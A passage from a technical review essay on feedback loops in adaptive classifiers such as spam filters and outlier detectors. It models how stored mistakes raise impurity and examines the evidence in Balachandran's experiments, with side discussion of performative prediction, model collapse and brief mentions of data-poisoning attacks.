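|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 27 weeks | 2.9% | 4.0% |
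| 0.9 | 20% | 138 weeks | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 277 weeks | 4.9% | 19.1% |
| 0.98 | 100% | 693 weeks | 5.1% | 22.9% |

After a year, the last three stores differ by about five messages in 1,000, which is less than chance alone would produce. One will settle at 20% and another will eventually contain nothing but spam, but an operator who had watched impurity all year could not tell which store would fill with spam.

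The higher levels also require the filter to deliver spam more readily than legitimate mail. Spam makes up 40% of incoming mail, so a filter that delivered everything would admit only 40% spam. This filter could exceed that share because it delivers messages that resemble those in its store. If a filter's other rules still caught the most obvious spam, its curve might flatten much earlier.

Impurity returns to its resting level at the same rate from above or below. When *b* = 0.9, half of the excess impurity caused by an attack remains after 138 weeks. If the operator removes every spam message from the store, impurity takes just as long to climb halfway back. Each week, the gap between impurity and its resting level shrinks by a fraction equal to (items admitted ÷ items stored) × (1 − *b*), which is 0.5% in this case. Without feedback, half the gap would close in about 13.5 weeks, so feedback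 lengthens recovery by roughly the same factor as it raises final impurity.

Replacing 100 messages a week would halve all of these times, but it would not change the resting levels, which the admission curve determines in this model.

A store that never discards anything recovers far more slowly, because each new batch is a smaller part of the whole. The store must grow by a factor of 2 to the power 1/(1 − *b*) to halve an excess, which is fourfold when *b* = 0.5, 1,024-fold when *b* = 0.9 and about a million-fold when *b* = 0.95. Keeping all old data made the web detector harder for an attacker to shift, but with strong feedback it would also make past mistakes nearly permanent.

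Strong feedback also makes the impurity of a fixed-size store vary more. If the filter picks each new message independently, the standard deviation of impurity is about 0.9 percentage points around the 4% level for *b* = 0.5, and about 7 points around the 40% level for *b* = 0.95. Balachandran's proofs of recovery speed and variation assume that the store discards items at random. Discarding the oldest items first leaves the resting level unchanged but adds a delay, because the discarded items reflect the store's impurity at an earlier time.

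### The comparison with an epidemic

Balachandran calls *b* a reproduction number, epidemiologists' term for the average number of people one infected person infects. The comparison is exact for the mail filter, where one extra spam message raises impurity by a thousandth and so adds 0.05*b* spam messages to each week's 50 admissions. The message stays for 20 weeks on average, so it brings in *b* others.

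A measles outbreak in California in 2014 and 2015 shows how much an outbreak can grow even when the reproduction number is below one. In *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak*, Blumberg, Worden and colleagues (2015) started with 40 Californians who were exposed at a Disney theme park, and estimated a reproduction number of 0.69. At that value, the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.69), or about 3.2, times the initial number of cases. The state eventually counted 131 cases, including the first 40, which is about 3.3 times the initial number.

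Their 95% confidence interval ran from 0.48 to 1.04. At the lower end, each initial case would lead to about two cases in total, and at values above one, an outbreak could keep growing. Similarly, for a store with *b* close to one, a small error in measuring *b* produces a very large error in the predicted impurity.

The comparison with an epidemic fails below the threshold. An epidemic with a reproduction number below one dies out if no more infected people arrive, but a classifier keeps making base errors even when its store is clean, so *a* acts as a constant supply of new cases. A closer equivalent is a country that infected travellers keep entering. *Impact of Infective Immigrants on COVID-19 Dynamics* explains that with such an inflow there is no disease-free equilibrium and no basic reproduction number. *The ecological dynamics of the coronavirus epidemics during transmission from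 outside sources* describes how the number of cases instead fluctuates around a level where imports balance the decline.

A loop with a true epidemic threshold would have no such supply. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, models one in which AI-generated text contaminates collections of training data, and those collections contaminate the next AI models. The reproduction number is:

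*R*₀ = √[(β_D × β_M) / ((γ_D + μ_D) × (γ_M + μ_M))]

The two β terms are the rates at which contaminated models spoil data and contaminated data spoil models. The γ terms are the rates at which people clean the data and retrain the models, and the μ terms are the rates at which data and models go out of use. The formula takes a square root because contamination has to pass through both data and models to complete a cycle.

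This model has a clean state, which is stable when *R*₀ is below one. Above one, contamination settles at a partial level, because cleaning continues and fewer clean collections and models remain to infect. Wang calculates *R*₀ values of 1.10, 2.62 and 6.63 for optimistic, middle and pessimistic scenarios, but describes them as illustrations, not measurements. The clean state exists only because clean models never contaminate anything in the equations. If they occasionally did, the clean state would disappear, as it does in the mail filter.

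### Sudden jumps

If the curve is a straight line, a small change in the base error always produces a gradual change in the resting level, but this may not hold if the curve is S-shaped. An S-shaped curve can arise when the filter classifies each message by a vote among its closest matches in the store. A few scattered spam messages have little effect because legitimate messages outvote them. Errors rise quickly once spam is common enough to win many of these votes. The curve then flattens because the filter still admits some legitimate mail whatever the store contains.

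One curve of this shape is:

q(ρ) = *a* + 0.8ρ²/(ρ² + 0.18)

The number of resting points depends on the base error:

| Base error *a* | Stable levels of impurity | Unstable point between them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.2% | None |
| 4% | 5.2% and 52% | 27% |
| 7% | 61% | None |

Suppose spammers slowly get better at evading the filter. As the base error rises from 2% to 6%, resting impurity increases from about 2% to 11%. Just above 6.1%, the lower resting point disappears and the resting level jumps from 14% to 59%, although the store's impurity takes time to climb to the new level.

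The operator then improves the filter and brings the base error back down to 4%. Impurity was about 5% the last time the base error was 4%, but now it falls only to 52%, because the contaminated store still produces enough errors to stay contaminated. To restore the old state by improving the filter alone, the operator has to reduce the base error below about 2.4%. Physicists and engineers call this dependence on past as well as present conditions hysteresis.

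Cleaning the store would work better. With a base error of 4%, removing enough spam to bring impurity below 27% would let it fall back to 5% on its own. The effect of a clean-up can be permanent with an S-shaped curve, whereas it is only temporary with a straight-line curve.

An attacker can exploit the same gap. At a base error of 4%, the store normally holds about 52 spam messages. If an attacker pushes the number above 267, even briefly, the filter's own mistakes will tend to bring it to about 520 after the attack stops. The amount of poison an attacker needs can therefore depend on how close the store already is to its unstable point.

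Balachandran proves that S-shaped curves produce these jumps if they are steep enough and cross the diagonal in the right places. The proof describes average behaviour as conditions change slowly. The stream rate never changed within a run, so the experiments did not test whether impurity follows a different path when the rate is changed back. The measured curves were close to straight lines, so hysteresis in a deployed classifier remains a prediction.

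### When retraining settles on one model

A model that is repeatedly retrained can also settle or fail to settle, as a store's impurity can. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studied predictions that change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the new outcomes, and the new model changes the outcomes again.

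Their main theorem uses three quantities:

- ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- β limits how strongly the slope of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, can respond to changes in the data or the model.
- γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward around the best model.

Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.6, a model that starts 10 units from the final model is at most 6 units away after one retraining and 3.6 after two. If ε is below γ/β, repeated retraining converges on a single model. Perdomo and colleagues call this model performatively stable because retraining on the outcomes it produces gives the same model.

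In one of their examples, a coin lands heads with probability ½ + μ + εθ, where θ is the model's predicted departure from ½. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), which has the same form as the resting level of a store, *a*/(1 − *b*). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the model predicts a 62.5% probability of heads, which matches the coin's actual probability.

That prediction is correct, so the threshold marks whether a loop is guaranteed to settle, not whether it is contaminated. Above the threshold, the model can alternate forever, like the hospital scores that switched between 40% and 20%. Doctors there treated only patients above a fixed score, so a tiny change in the model could cause a large change in outcomes.

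Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing, though it does not always fail. The loss of a neural network generally does not curve upward in every direction, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence for many of the classifiers in use.

A stable model can also perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest average loss of all available models, when each is measured on the data it produces. This happens when ε is between half the threshold and the threshold itself, so retraining would reliably converge on the worst model.

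Retraining converges more easily when the model does not affect some of the outcomes. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if half of the data is unaffected, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity to the model in the other half. But outside changes to the unaffected half can move the stable point, so retraining may have to keep adjusting to it.

### When human labels limit the bias

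In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) considered a dataset that grows in rounds. In each round, people label *m* new items and the current model pseudo-labels another *k*. The developer then trains the next model on everything collected so far.

The theorem tracks a chosen bias, such as how far the share of images labelled "dog" departs from the true share. Suppose training never produces a model whose labels are more than δ away from the training data on this measure. However many rounds follow, the bias then stays within:

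δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*

If *b* is the share of new labels that come from the model, (*m* + *k*)/*m* equals 1/(1 − *b*). The bias is at most five times δ with 80% model labels and at most twice δ with 50%. There is no critical share below 100%, because any fixed share of human labels keeps the bound finite. A developer can count *b* directly, unlike the feedback slope of a store.

The guarantee holds only if the human labels are free of the bias in question and the stream of items does not drift. The value of δ must also hold for any mixture of labels the loop might produce, and must not rise as the dataset grows. Labels can be inaccurate even when the bias is low, since a model that labels 100 dogs as cats and 100 cats as dogs still gets the share of dogs exactly right.

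In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, the bound was most useful when the initial bias was small. They trained an image classifier on data in which half of the pictures showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of images it labelled "dog" rose by 0.8 percentage points when 80% of the labels came from the model, and by 0.3 points when 50% did. Both increases were well within the bound. The classifier's overall accuracy also improved because it had more data.

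Another test used photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model predicted "female" for 90%, so δ was about 20 percentage points. With a factor of two or five, the bound exceeded 100%, so it ruled nothing out. After 16 rounds, the models predicted "female" 95% of the time when half the labels came from models, and 97% when four fifths did.

How a model chooses its labels helps explain the difference. Suppose two thirds of a set of indistinguishable photographs show nurses and one third show doctors. A classifier that always picks the likeliest label will call everyone a nurse, and the next dataset will contain too many nurses. A classifier that picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time will make more mistakes, but it will preserve the proportions.

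The bound failed in one test on a language model that always searched for the most probable text. The average number of quotation marks in its output rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the predicted maximum. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model only, and later models could exceed it.

### When a model trains on its own output

Generative models, which produce data such as images, can form a loop without assigning any labels. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, analysed a model that repeatedly trains on a fixed set of real data plus samples of its own output. For every real item, the training set contains λ synthetic ones. Small errors in the model shrink with each retraining if:

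λ(1 + *Ld*/*c*) < ½

Here *d* is the distance between the real data and the output of the best model available. The constant *c* measures how sharply the fit worsens away from that model, and *L* measures how much this sharpness can vary with the data. If the best model is perfect, *d* is zero and the condition is λ < ½. Since λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data, synthetic items must then make up less than a third of the total.

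Let *x* be the left side of the condition. Each retraining then multiplies a small error by at most *x*/(1 − *x*), so if *x* is 0.2, the error shrinks to a quarter or less each time. This bound applies only to a model that starts close to the best one, and it assumes unlimited samples. With finite samples, every round adds a new error. Bertrand and colleagues show that if each retraining multiplies old errors by a factor *r* below 1, the accumulated error is at most about 1/(1 − *r*) times the error from one round, apart from a term that grows very slowly.

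The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, on a standard set of small images, one image generator remained stable with equal amounts of real and synthetic data, twice the proportion the theorem covers. On images of faces, the same type of generator was stable when λ was below 0.5 but could deteriorate at λ = 1. All the models deteriorated when trained only on their own output.

The conditions in these theorems protect against different failures:

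| Result | Condition | What the condition guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Balachandran, straight-line curve | *a* + *b* < 1 | Some of the store remains correct |
| Wang | *R*₀ < 1 | A small amount of contamination dies out |
| Perdomo and colleagues | ε < γ/β | Repeated retraining converges on one model |
| Taori and Hashimoto | Some human labels in every round | The chosen bias stays below a fixed limit |
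| Bertrand and colleagues | λ(1 + *Ld*/*c*) < ½ | A model close to the best one moves closer |

A system can therefore satisfy one condition and still fail in another way. For example, a store that is 90% wrong is below the threshold for complete contamination, but few operators would consider it safe. The factor 1/(1 − *b*) recurs because each loop carries over a fixed fraction *b* of its existing error and then adds more. The fraction may describe wrong items, model parameters or a bias, so a value measured in one kind of loop cannot simply be used in another.

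### Whether one number can describe the store

The impurity model treats all wrong items alike. A store with 20 unrelated spam messages has the same impurity as one with 20 copies of a fake invoice, but the copies will do much more to help the next fake invoice get through. Balachandran acknowledges that using a single number to describe the store is a simplification and suggests that future models account for how wrong items cluster.

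An average feedback slope can hide severe contamination in one category. Suppose the mail filter reserves 100 of its 1,000 places for invoices and 900 for other mail, and each kind of message affects only its own kind. The base error is 2% for both, but the feedback slope is 0.98 for invoices and 0.5 for other mail. Using the average slope of 0.548 gives a predicted resting impurity of 4.4%. But the other mail settles at 4% and the invoices at 100%, meaning every stored invoice is fake, and overall impurity is 13.6%.

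Pseudo-labels can be uneven in this way in practice. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) describes a method for labeling networks in which a language model labels a few items and a second model extends the labels to the rest. Errors differ between clusters of similar items and can reinforce themselves as the training set grows. The method therefore requires higher confidence to accept a pseudo-label in an unreliable cluster, because a single average error rate would hide the differences between clusters.

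If different kinds of item also affect one another, the single slope *b* becomes a table of slopes, one for each pair. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analysed this situation for groups of generative models that train on each other's output. In their analysis, small disturbances die away if the table's spectral radius is below one. The spectral radius is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks per round in the long run as it passes through the network.

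A single link in such a network may not show whether errors will grow overall. Suppose two filters learn only from each other, and errors grow by a factor of 1.8 in one direction but shrink by a factor of 0.5 in the other. A full circuit multiplies the errors by 0.9, so they fade even though one link amplifies them. If the stronger link rises to 2.2, a full circuit multiplies them by 1.1, and they grow. Wei and colleagues also warn that reducing a network to one measure of overall strength can hide the cycle that makes it unstable.

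An attack can also leave impurity unchanged or nearly so. The spam messages that made SpamBayes block legitimate mail were correctly labeled, so they did not increase the share of wrong items in the training data. The five altered copies that made malware classifiers flag TikTok were mislabeled, but they raised impurity by only 0.015 percentage points. A straight line fitted to the whole store would predict almost no effect from either attack.

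## How well the threshold model fits measurements

Balachandran tested the threshold model on the detectors described earlier, which store apparent outliers. The experiments showed that the store can fill with ordinary items and ruin detection. They are weaker evidence for the model's explanation, because the selection rule would often have filled the store with mistakes even without feedback.

### The 96 settings

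Each setting combined an encoder (a neural network that turns an item into a list of numbers), a collection of ordinary items, and a collection of outliers. In some settings, the encoder had learned to classify photographs of animals and vehicles, and the outliers were photographs of house numbers. Other settings used text or documents. Balachandran left out settings where detection was almost perfect or very poor before any adaptation.

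Outliers made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the stream. They arrived either steadily, with every item equally likely to be an outlier, or in bursts. With five random seeds for each combination, the main experiment had 96 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 3,840 runs.

The detector received unlabelled items in batches. The more an item resembled those in the outlier store, the more suspicious the detector considered it. It added a fixed share of each batch to the store, choosing the most suspicious items. An ordinary item stored by mistake therefore made similar ordinary items look more suspicious, which is the feedback loop in the model.

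### How much detection suffered

Balachandran measured detection by AUROC, another name for the AUC used in the hospital studies. Here it measures how often the detector rates an outlier as more suspicious than an ordinary item. Random guessing scores 0.5.

In bursty streams with at most 10% outliers, the adaptive detector's AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than that of a frozen detector with no outlier store. If the frozen detector ranked the outlier above the ordinary item in 90 of every 100 pairs, the adaptive one would do so in about 74. More than 90% of the items in the adaptive detector's outlier store were ordinary. The 0.163 figure is an average, although the paper's abstract presents it as the largest loss. With 1% outliers arriving in bursts, AUROC fell in all 96 settings, by as much as 0.41.

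The detector was supposed to flag 10% of ordinary items, but once its store was contaminated, it flagged almost nothing. An operator who watched only false alarms would have missed the failure, because the false positive rate looked excellent even as the detector became much worse at ranking items.

Balachandran repeated the experiment with five new random seeds and the same encoders and datasets. The average loss fell to 0.114, with 84% of the runs harmed and impurity at 93%. This shows that the collapse did not depend on a few unlucky random draws, but not that the result would hold for other data.

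Contamination may not explain the whole loss. Balachandran also reports that scoring items against the outlier store reduced accuracy even when the store was clean, so the figure of 0.163 includes some loss from using the store at all.

### Why rare outliers were the worst case

A fixed quota forces the detector to store ordinary items when outliers are scarce, as in the earlier example of a store of fraudulent messages. Suppose the detector stores 10% of each batch of 64 items, rounded up to seven. If 1% of the stream are outliers and they arrive steadily, a batch contains 0.64 outliers on average. Even a detector that ranked every item perfectly would then store more than six ordinary items per batch on average, so about 91% of the items it stored would be wrong.

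The same calculation gives a minimum of about 55% when outliers make up 5% of the stream, 18% when they make up 10%, and almost zero when they make up half.

Bursts of outliers raise the minimum share of wrong admissions. If outliers filled whole batches, a stream with 10% outliers would have none in nine out of ten batches, and the minimum would rise from 18% under steady arrival to 90%. Bursts make less difference when only 1% of the stream is outliers, because the detector must then admit mostly ordinary items even under steady arrival.

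Balachandran also varied the share of each batch that the detector had to store, using 12 of the settings and bursty streams with 1% or 5% outliers:

| Share of each batch stored | Average loss of AUROC | Runs harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 | 61% |
| 10% | 0.15 | 79% |
| 20% | 0.29 | 92% |
| 30% | 0.31 | 92% |
| 50% | 0.37 | 99% |

This is good evidence that forced admission is harmful. It also suggests a simple precaution, which is to let the detector store nothing when a batch contains nothing suspicious.

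### One line for every stream

To measure the admission curve, Balachandran took 4.3 million admissions from all the stream rates, sorted them into 12 bands according to the store's impurity at the time, and fitted a straight line to the share that were wrong in each band. The last column below applies the formula *a*/(1 − *b*) to the published coefficients:

| Data | Base error *a* | Feedback slope *b* | Resting impurity |
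|---|---|---|---|
| Images, encoders trained on similar images | 0.045 | 0.947 | 85% |
| Images, general-purpose encoders | 0.046 | 0.947 | 87% |
| Documents | 0.066 | 0.944 | 100% |
| Text | 0.045 | 0.947 | 85% |
| All | 0.048 | 0.947 | 91% |

The lines account for at least 99.6% of the variation between bands. But each band averages many admissions, which hides most of the variation between individual batches.

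The coefficients satisfy *a* ≥ 1 − *b* only for documents, although Balachandran writes that they do so in every setting and that every store should therefore end up completely contaminated. For text, *a* is 0.045 and 1 − *b* is 0.053, so the predicted level is about 85%, and rounding cannot account for the gap.

Because *b* is so close to one, small differences in it greatly change the resting impurity. The slopes for individual settings ranged only from 0.929 to 0.959, but if *a* is 0.048, a slope of 0.929 gives a resting impurity of 68%, and a slope of 0.959 gives complete contamination.

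### A separate line for each stream rate

The pooled line describes a mixture of streams that no single detector would meet. In an appendix, Balachandran fitted each stream rate separately, and the coefficients changed completely. The second column below gives the minimum share of wrong admissions under steady arrival, calculated as before for a detector that stores seven of every 64 items:

| Stream rate | Minimum wrong share | Base error *a* | Feedback slope *b* | Resting impurity | Amplification factor |
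|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% | 1.03 |
| 5% | 55% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% | 10 |

The pooled slope of 0.947 corresponds to an amplification factor of about 19, but the measured factor was only 1.03 at a stream rate of 1%, where detection suffered most. Even with a clean store, 94% of admissions at this rate were wrong, and feedback added only about three percentage points. The collapse therefore came almost entirely from forced admission. Balachandran acknowledges that the base error drove it, though the paper's opening pages describe it as a feedback loop.

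The fitted base errors are also close to the minimums in the second column, which assume no feedback and perfect ranking. The match is only rough, because the fits cover bursty as well as steady streams. The base error at 5% is slightly below its supposed minimum. Still, the batch size, the number of items stored and the stream rate would have been enough to predict most of the contamination at 1%.

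Feedback appears to matter more when outliers are common. At a stream rate of 10%, feedback raises impurity from 17% to 74%. At 50%, the amplification factor is 10, but the store stays 80% correct because the base error is so small. A high amplification factor alone does not indicate danger.

### A slope without feedback

Even the slopes in that table may overstate feedback. When a store is at its resting level, the share of wrong items among new admissions equals the share already in the store, which is its impurity. If several stores have settled at different levels for reasons unrelated to feedback, a graph of the first share against the second will still have a slope of one.

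Suppose half the stream consists of outliers and there is no feedback. With steady arrival, a good detector makes no wrong admissions, so impurity stays at 0%. With long bursts, half the batches contain no outliers, so about half of all admissions are wrong and impurity settles near 50%. A line through these two cases has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. Balachandran's fit at this stream rate, which appears to combine steady and bursty streams, gave *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.90.

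Bursts can create the same pattern within one run. During a long stretch without outliers, every admission is wrong and the store fills with ordinary items. High impurity and wrong admissions then occur together because the lack of outliers causes both.

Results from a second detector in the same experiments suggest that the pooled slope is a poor measure of feedback. This detector stored the items that looked most ordinary, so the items it stored by mistake were outliers. Its pooled slope was 1.006. If the slope measured feedback, any base error would eventually have contaminated the whole store, but the detector lost only 0.026 of AUROC on average in bursty streams with few outliers, and its impurity stayed close to zero at a stream rate of 1%.

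Balachandran accepts that the pooled slope reflects the rule of storing a fixed share, and cites a gated detector as a control. That detector did not use its store to decide what to admit, and its mistakes were almost unrelated to impurity. But it could also admit nothing, so the comparison removed forced admission along with feedback. Stored mistakes did change the scores of similar items, but the fits cannot show how much of the slope this feedback caused.

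### The critical stream rate

The most striking claim for the model is that it correctly predicted the critical stream rate, the lowest rate at which resting impurity reaches 50%, in all 96 settings. Balachandran counts a prediction as correct if it is within half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) of the observed value, which was about 1%.

The measured critical rate of 1% was also the lowest rate tested. Impurity falls as outliers become more common, so a store that is more than half wrong when outliers make up 1% of the stream would be at least as bad at 0.5%. With no outliers, every item the detector stored would be wrong, so the true critical rate under this definition is probably zero.

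This makes the 96 matches weak evidence. To get a setting right, the model only had to predict that more than half of the store would be wrong at 1%, and the forced-admission calculation already gives 91%. A model with no feedback would have passed the same test. The predictions also used coefficients fitted to the detectors' own admissions.

Measuring the stream rate at which impurity falls back below half would be a harder test of the model. The fitted levels imply a rate between 10% and 50%, but Balachandran ran no streams in that range.

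The experiments did not test the model's sudden jumps. They also did not cover classifiers that retrain, because Balachandran computed each item's features once and reused them.

### Detectors that choose items differently

Balachandran modelled the two detectors on published methods, but neither original stores a fixed share of each batch. The outlier store is based on *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which uses a queue of limited size. Once the queue is full, a new item enters only if it looks more like an outlier than the least outlier-like item already there, which it replaces. The method judges this by comparing each item with a fixed set of ordinary training data, so wrong items in the queue do not make it easier for similar items to enter, though they do affect the final detection scores.

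Yang and colleagues tested this method on a shuffled stream of 10,000 ordinary images and 100 outliers. The stream rate was close to the lowest in Balachandran's experiments. AUROC settled within the first ten batches, whatever the queue contained at the start. If the queue had its usual 2,048 places for this dataset, outliers from the stream could have filled at most 5% of them. The stream had no bursts, and the result does not show that the queue improved detection on it. Yang and colleagues also found that with a very large queue, the method collects ordinary images and detects outliers less well.

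The other detector follows a method from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, which stores an item as an outlier only if its score passes a fixed threshold. A batch of ordinary items may then add nothing. But the method can still go wrong when outliers are rare. In the version for large image collections, the threshold wrongly flags about 5% of ordinary items, and the method stores whatever it flags. If 100 of 10,000 items were outliers, it would store about 495 ordinary items and at most 100 outliers, so at least 83% of the apparent outliers in the store would be ordinary items.

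Zhang and colleagues had already tested a different scoring rule, which compared each item's distance from known ordinary data with its distance from stored outliers. The average AUROC was 99.8% when the store held genuine outliers. It fell to 1.8% when the detector had to collect its own apparent outliers during the test, meaning that it ranked almost every pair of an outlier and an ordinary item the wrong way round. The researchers attributed the drop to the store being empty at the start and taking in ordinary items later, and they chose another scoring rule.

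### Other adaptive systems

For some methods, common outliers do more harm than rare ones. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) tested image classifiers that adapt to each batch they receive. Both classification and outlier detection got worse as the share of outliers rose from 25% to 50% and then 75%, because more of the data the classifiers adapted to was misleading. The tests did not include outlier rates as low as Balachandran's.

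Feedback can also reduce a store's impurity. *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026) describes an image classifier that keeps a store of examples for each class, first labelled by a model that makes mistakes. When many of the initial labels were wrong, updating the store during use gave better results than leaving it unchanged. This result is consistent with the threshold model, in which impurity falls in any store that starts just above a stable resting level.

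*When Normality Shifts* (2026) tracked the accuracy of pseudo-labels in detectors for tabular data, using four datasets. Accuracy fluctuated but did not steadily decline, so mistakes were not compounding. However, the study followed only the early rounds of adaptation, and a slow build-up can take a long time to become visible, as it did in the mail filter.

Systems that change the model itself can fail more abruptly. In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), an image classifier adapted to degraded photographs while the mix of classes kept changing. None of three runs with cautious updates collapsed, but four of eight with aggressive updates did. As error rose, the classifier assigned images to fewer and fewer classes. One would expect such different outcomes from the same set-up near an unstable point, where chance determines which way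 a system goes, but they don't prove that such a point exists. A model of impurity in a store would also need considerable changes to describe this kind of failure.

### Impurity is not the same as harm

Impurity alone does not determine a detector's performance. When Balachandran changed the random seeds, the average loss fell by almost a third, although the stores were still more than 90% wrong. The test of different storage shares supports this. At a stream rate of 1%, raising the share from 5% to 50% increases the minimum proportion of wrong admissions only from 84% to 98%, yet the average loss more than quadrupled. A larger share forces the detector to store more typical ordinary items as well as unusual ones, which may be why the loss rose so much.

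In an August 2026 study, Chae and colleagues directly examined how impurity relates to harm in detectors that look for defects in photographs of manufactured goods. These detectors store small patches of images that are supposed to show flawless products. If a patch of a new image matches nothing in the store, it is probably defective. The researchers added defective images, which made up about 5% of the training data, and compared ways of choosing which 1% of patches to store.

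One common rule repeatedly picks the patch that is furthest from all those chosen so far. This covers the full variety of the training data with few patches, but it also selects a disproportionate number of defects because they are unusual. In one test, defects appeared in 12,586 of about 3 million patches (0.42%), but in 2,065 of the 29,958 patches stored (6.9%). Across four combinations of dataset and detector, the rule over-represented defects by an average of 16 to 41 times, while random selection kept them in proportion.

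Most of this effect came from competition between images. When the researchers gave each image its own quota of patches and applied the rule separately within each one, defects were over-represented only about threefold.

The detector selected its patches once, before deployment, so there was no feedback. An operator who mistook ratios of 16 and 41 for amplification factors would use the formula 1/(1 − *b*) to calculate feedback slopes of 0.94 and 0.98. A store that is far more contaminated than its source is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a feedback loop.

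To see how much the defective patches mattered, Chae and colleagues filtered the training images before selecting patches. The filter kept the half of the images that other images could best reproduce, and the store stayed the same size. Contamination fell almost to zero. They measured detection by average precision, which combines the share of defective pixels found with the share of flagged pixels that are really defective:

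| Dataset and encoder | Contamination before filtering | Average precision before | Average precision after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec, WRN50 | 6.5% | 57.7 | 61.1 |
| MVTec, DINOv2 | 9.5% | 69.3 | 72.6 |
| VisA, WRN50 | 3.7% | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| VisA, DINOv2 | 4.7% | 47.3 | 51.6 |

Removing contamination helped on average in every case, but removing more did not always produce a larger gain. The most contaminated store gained 3.2 points, while one with half as much contamination gained 4.3. In the VisA tests with WRN50, filtering improved only 13 of 36 individual comparisons. The filter also discards useful images. Applying it to clean training data for six kinds of product lowered average precision by 0.9 points, so the table may understate the harm from contamination.

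Keeping 80% of the images instead of 50% raised average precision in all 12 comparisons, even though contamination also rose in 11 of them. The added contamination was tiny, since the stores built from 80% of the images averaged less than 0.05% defective patches. At that level, the extra ordinary images apparently helped more than the few extra defects hurt. The larger number of source images does not fully explain the gain, because average precision fell slightly in another test that used patches from many more ordinary images. Which ordinary examples a store contains also seems to matter, and impurity does not measure that.

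## Measuring the rates in a particular domain

To predict where a store's impurity will settle, an operator needs that system's base error *a* and feedback slope *b*. Balachandran considers fraud monitoring, intrusion detection and clinical monitoring within the theory's scope, but did not test it in those domains. He warns that operators must measure the coefficients again in each domain before trusting a predicted threshold. Measuring them requires labels, which arrive within minutes in some domains and after months or never in others.

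### Why a threshold from one domain does not predict another

The admission curve depends on the admission rule, the stream rate, the pattern of arrivals and the labels. Balachandran's experiments show the effect of the rule by testing two detectors on the same range of streams. When outliers made up 5% of the stream, the fitted slope was 0.42 for the detector that stored apparent outliers and 0.04 for the one that stored apparently ordinary items. When outliers made up half the stream, the slopes were 0.90 and 0.96. Separate fits for each stream rate show that the rate matters just as much. Bursts also affect the curve and may have inflated some of these slopes, which is another reason not to apply them elsewhere.

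Labels lower the curve by removing mistakes before they enter the store. In the mail filter with *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.9, impurity settles at 20% without user reports, and at about 2% if users report half of the delivered spam before the filter picks its new examples.

Real systems differ in all of these respects, even within one domain. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, tested malware detectors on two widely used collections of Android apps from the same period and found very different performance. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) studied programs that had reached the behavioural detector on users' computers because earlier checks had missed them. The researchers could find fewer than 10% of them in public sources. A curve fitted to a public collection may therefore describe a stream that the deployed detector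 never receives.

An operator cannot infer one system's threshold from a threshold fitted to another. The two might coincide, but the operator would have to measure both to find out.

In a recent fraud study, a threshold seen in three datasets failed to transfer to a fourth, although the study concerned audit evidence and not contamination. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, developed a rule for when a fraud team may let a model approve or block cases without review. The rule takes the error rate from past audits and adds an allowance for how much the risk may have changed since. In datasets of online payments, card transactions and blockchain transfers, automation stopped completely when the allowance reached 10% of the permitted risk per time period. Deng specified in advance that the same should happen with a fourth dataset, of synthetic bank account applications.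 There, the rule still automated 99% of decisions, because the audited error rate was so low that at least 71% of the permitted risk remained unused. The time period also varied between datasets, from an hour to a month, so the same nominal allowance represented different rates of change.

### The objection from a universal slope

Balachandran's pooled results seem to contradict this argument, because the feedback slope was nearly the same in all 96 settings. If images, text and documents share a slope, fraud and intrusion data might share it too.

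But all the settings used the same admission rule, the same four stream rates and the same two arrival patterns. Only the data and the encoders varied, so the agreement cannot show what happens when the other conditions change. Balachandran accepts that the common slope reflects the admission rule.

The objection has some force for an operator who uses that rule on a similar mix of streams, because changing the type of data made little difference to the pooled slope. But this operator would still need the slope for a single stream rate. Balachandran reports those slopes only as averages over all the data, so it is unclear whether they also agree between images, text and documents.

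### Why unlabelled data is not enough

Balachandran proved that drift and outliers can look identical, so *a* and *b* cannot in general be estimated from the stream alone, although that would take much less work than checking items. This also limits how well any detector can work without labels.

Suppose a detector gives unusual items higher scores. Before deployment, its developers set a threshold that 10% of ordinary items exceeded, and the operator wants to keep the false positive rate, α, at 10%. Then 1,000 new items arrive, and 145 of them score above the threshold. Two different situations could explain this:

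- All 1,000 items are ordinary, and drift has raised some of their scores.
- Ordinary items have not changed, but 50 of the 1,000 are outliers, with scores distributed exactly like those of the top 10% of ordinary items. The 950 ordinary items contribute 95 high scores and the outliers contribute 50.

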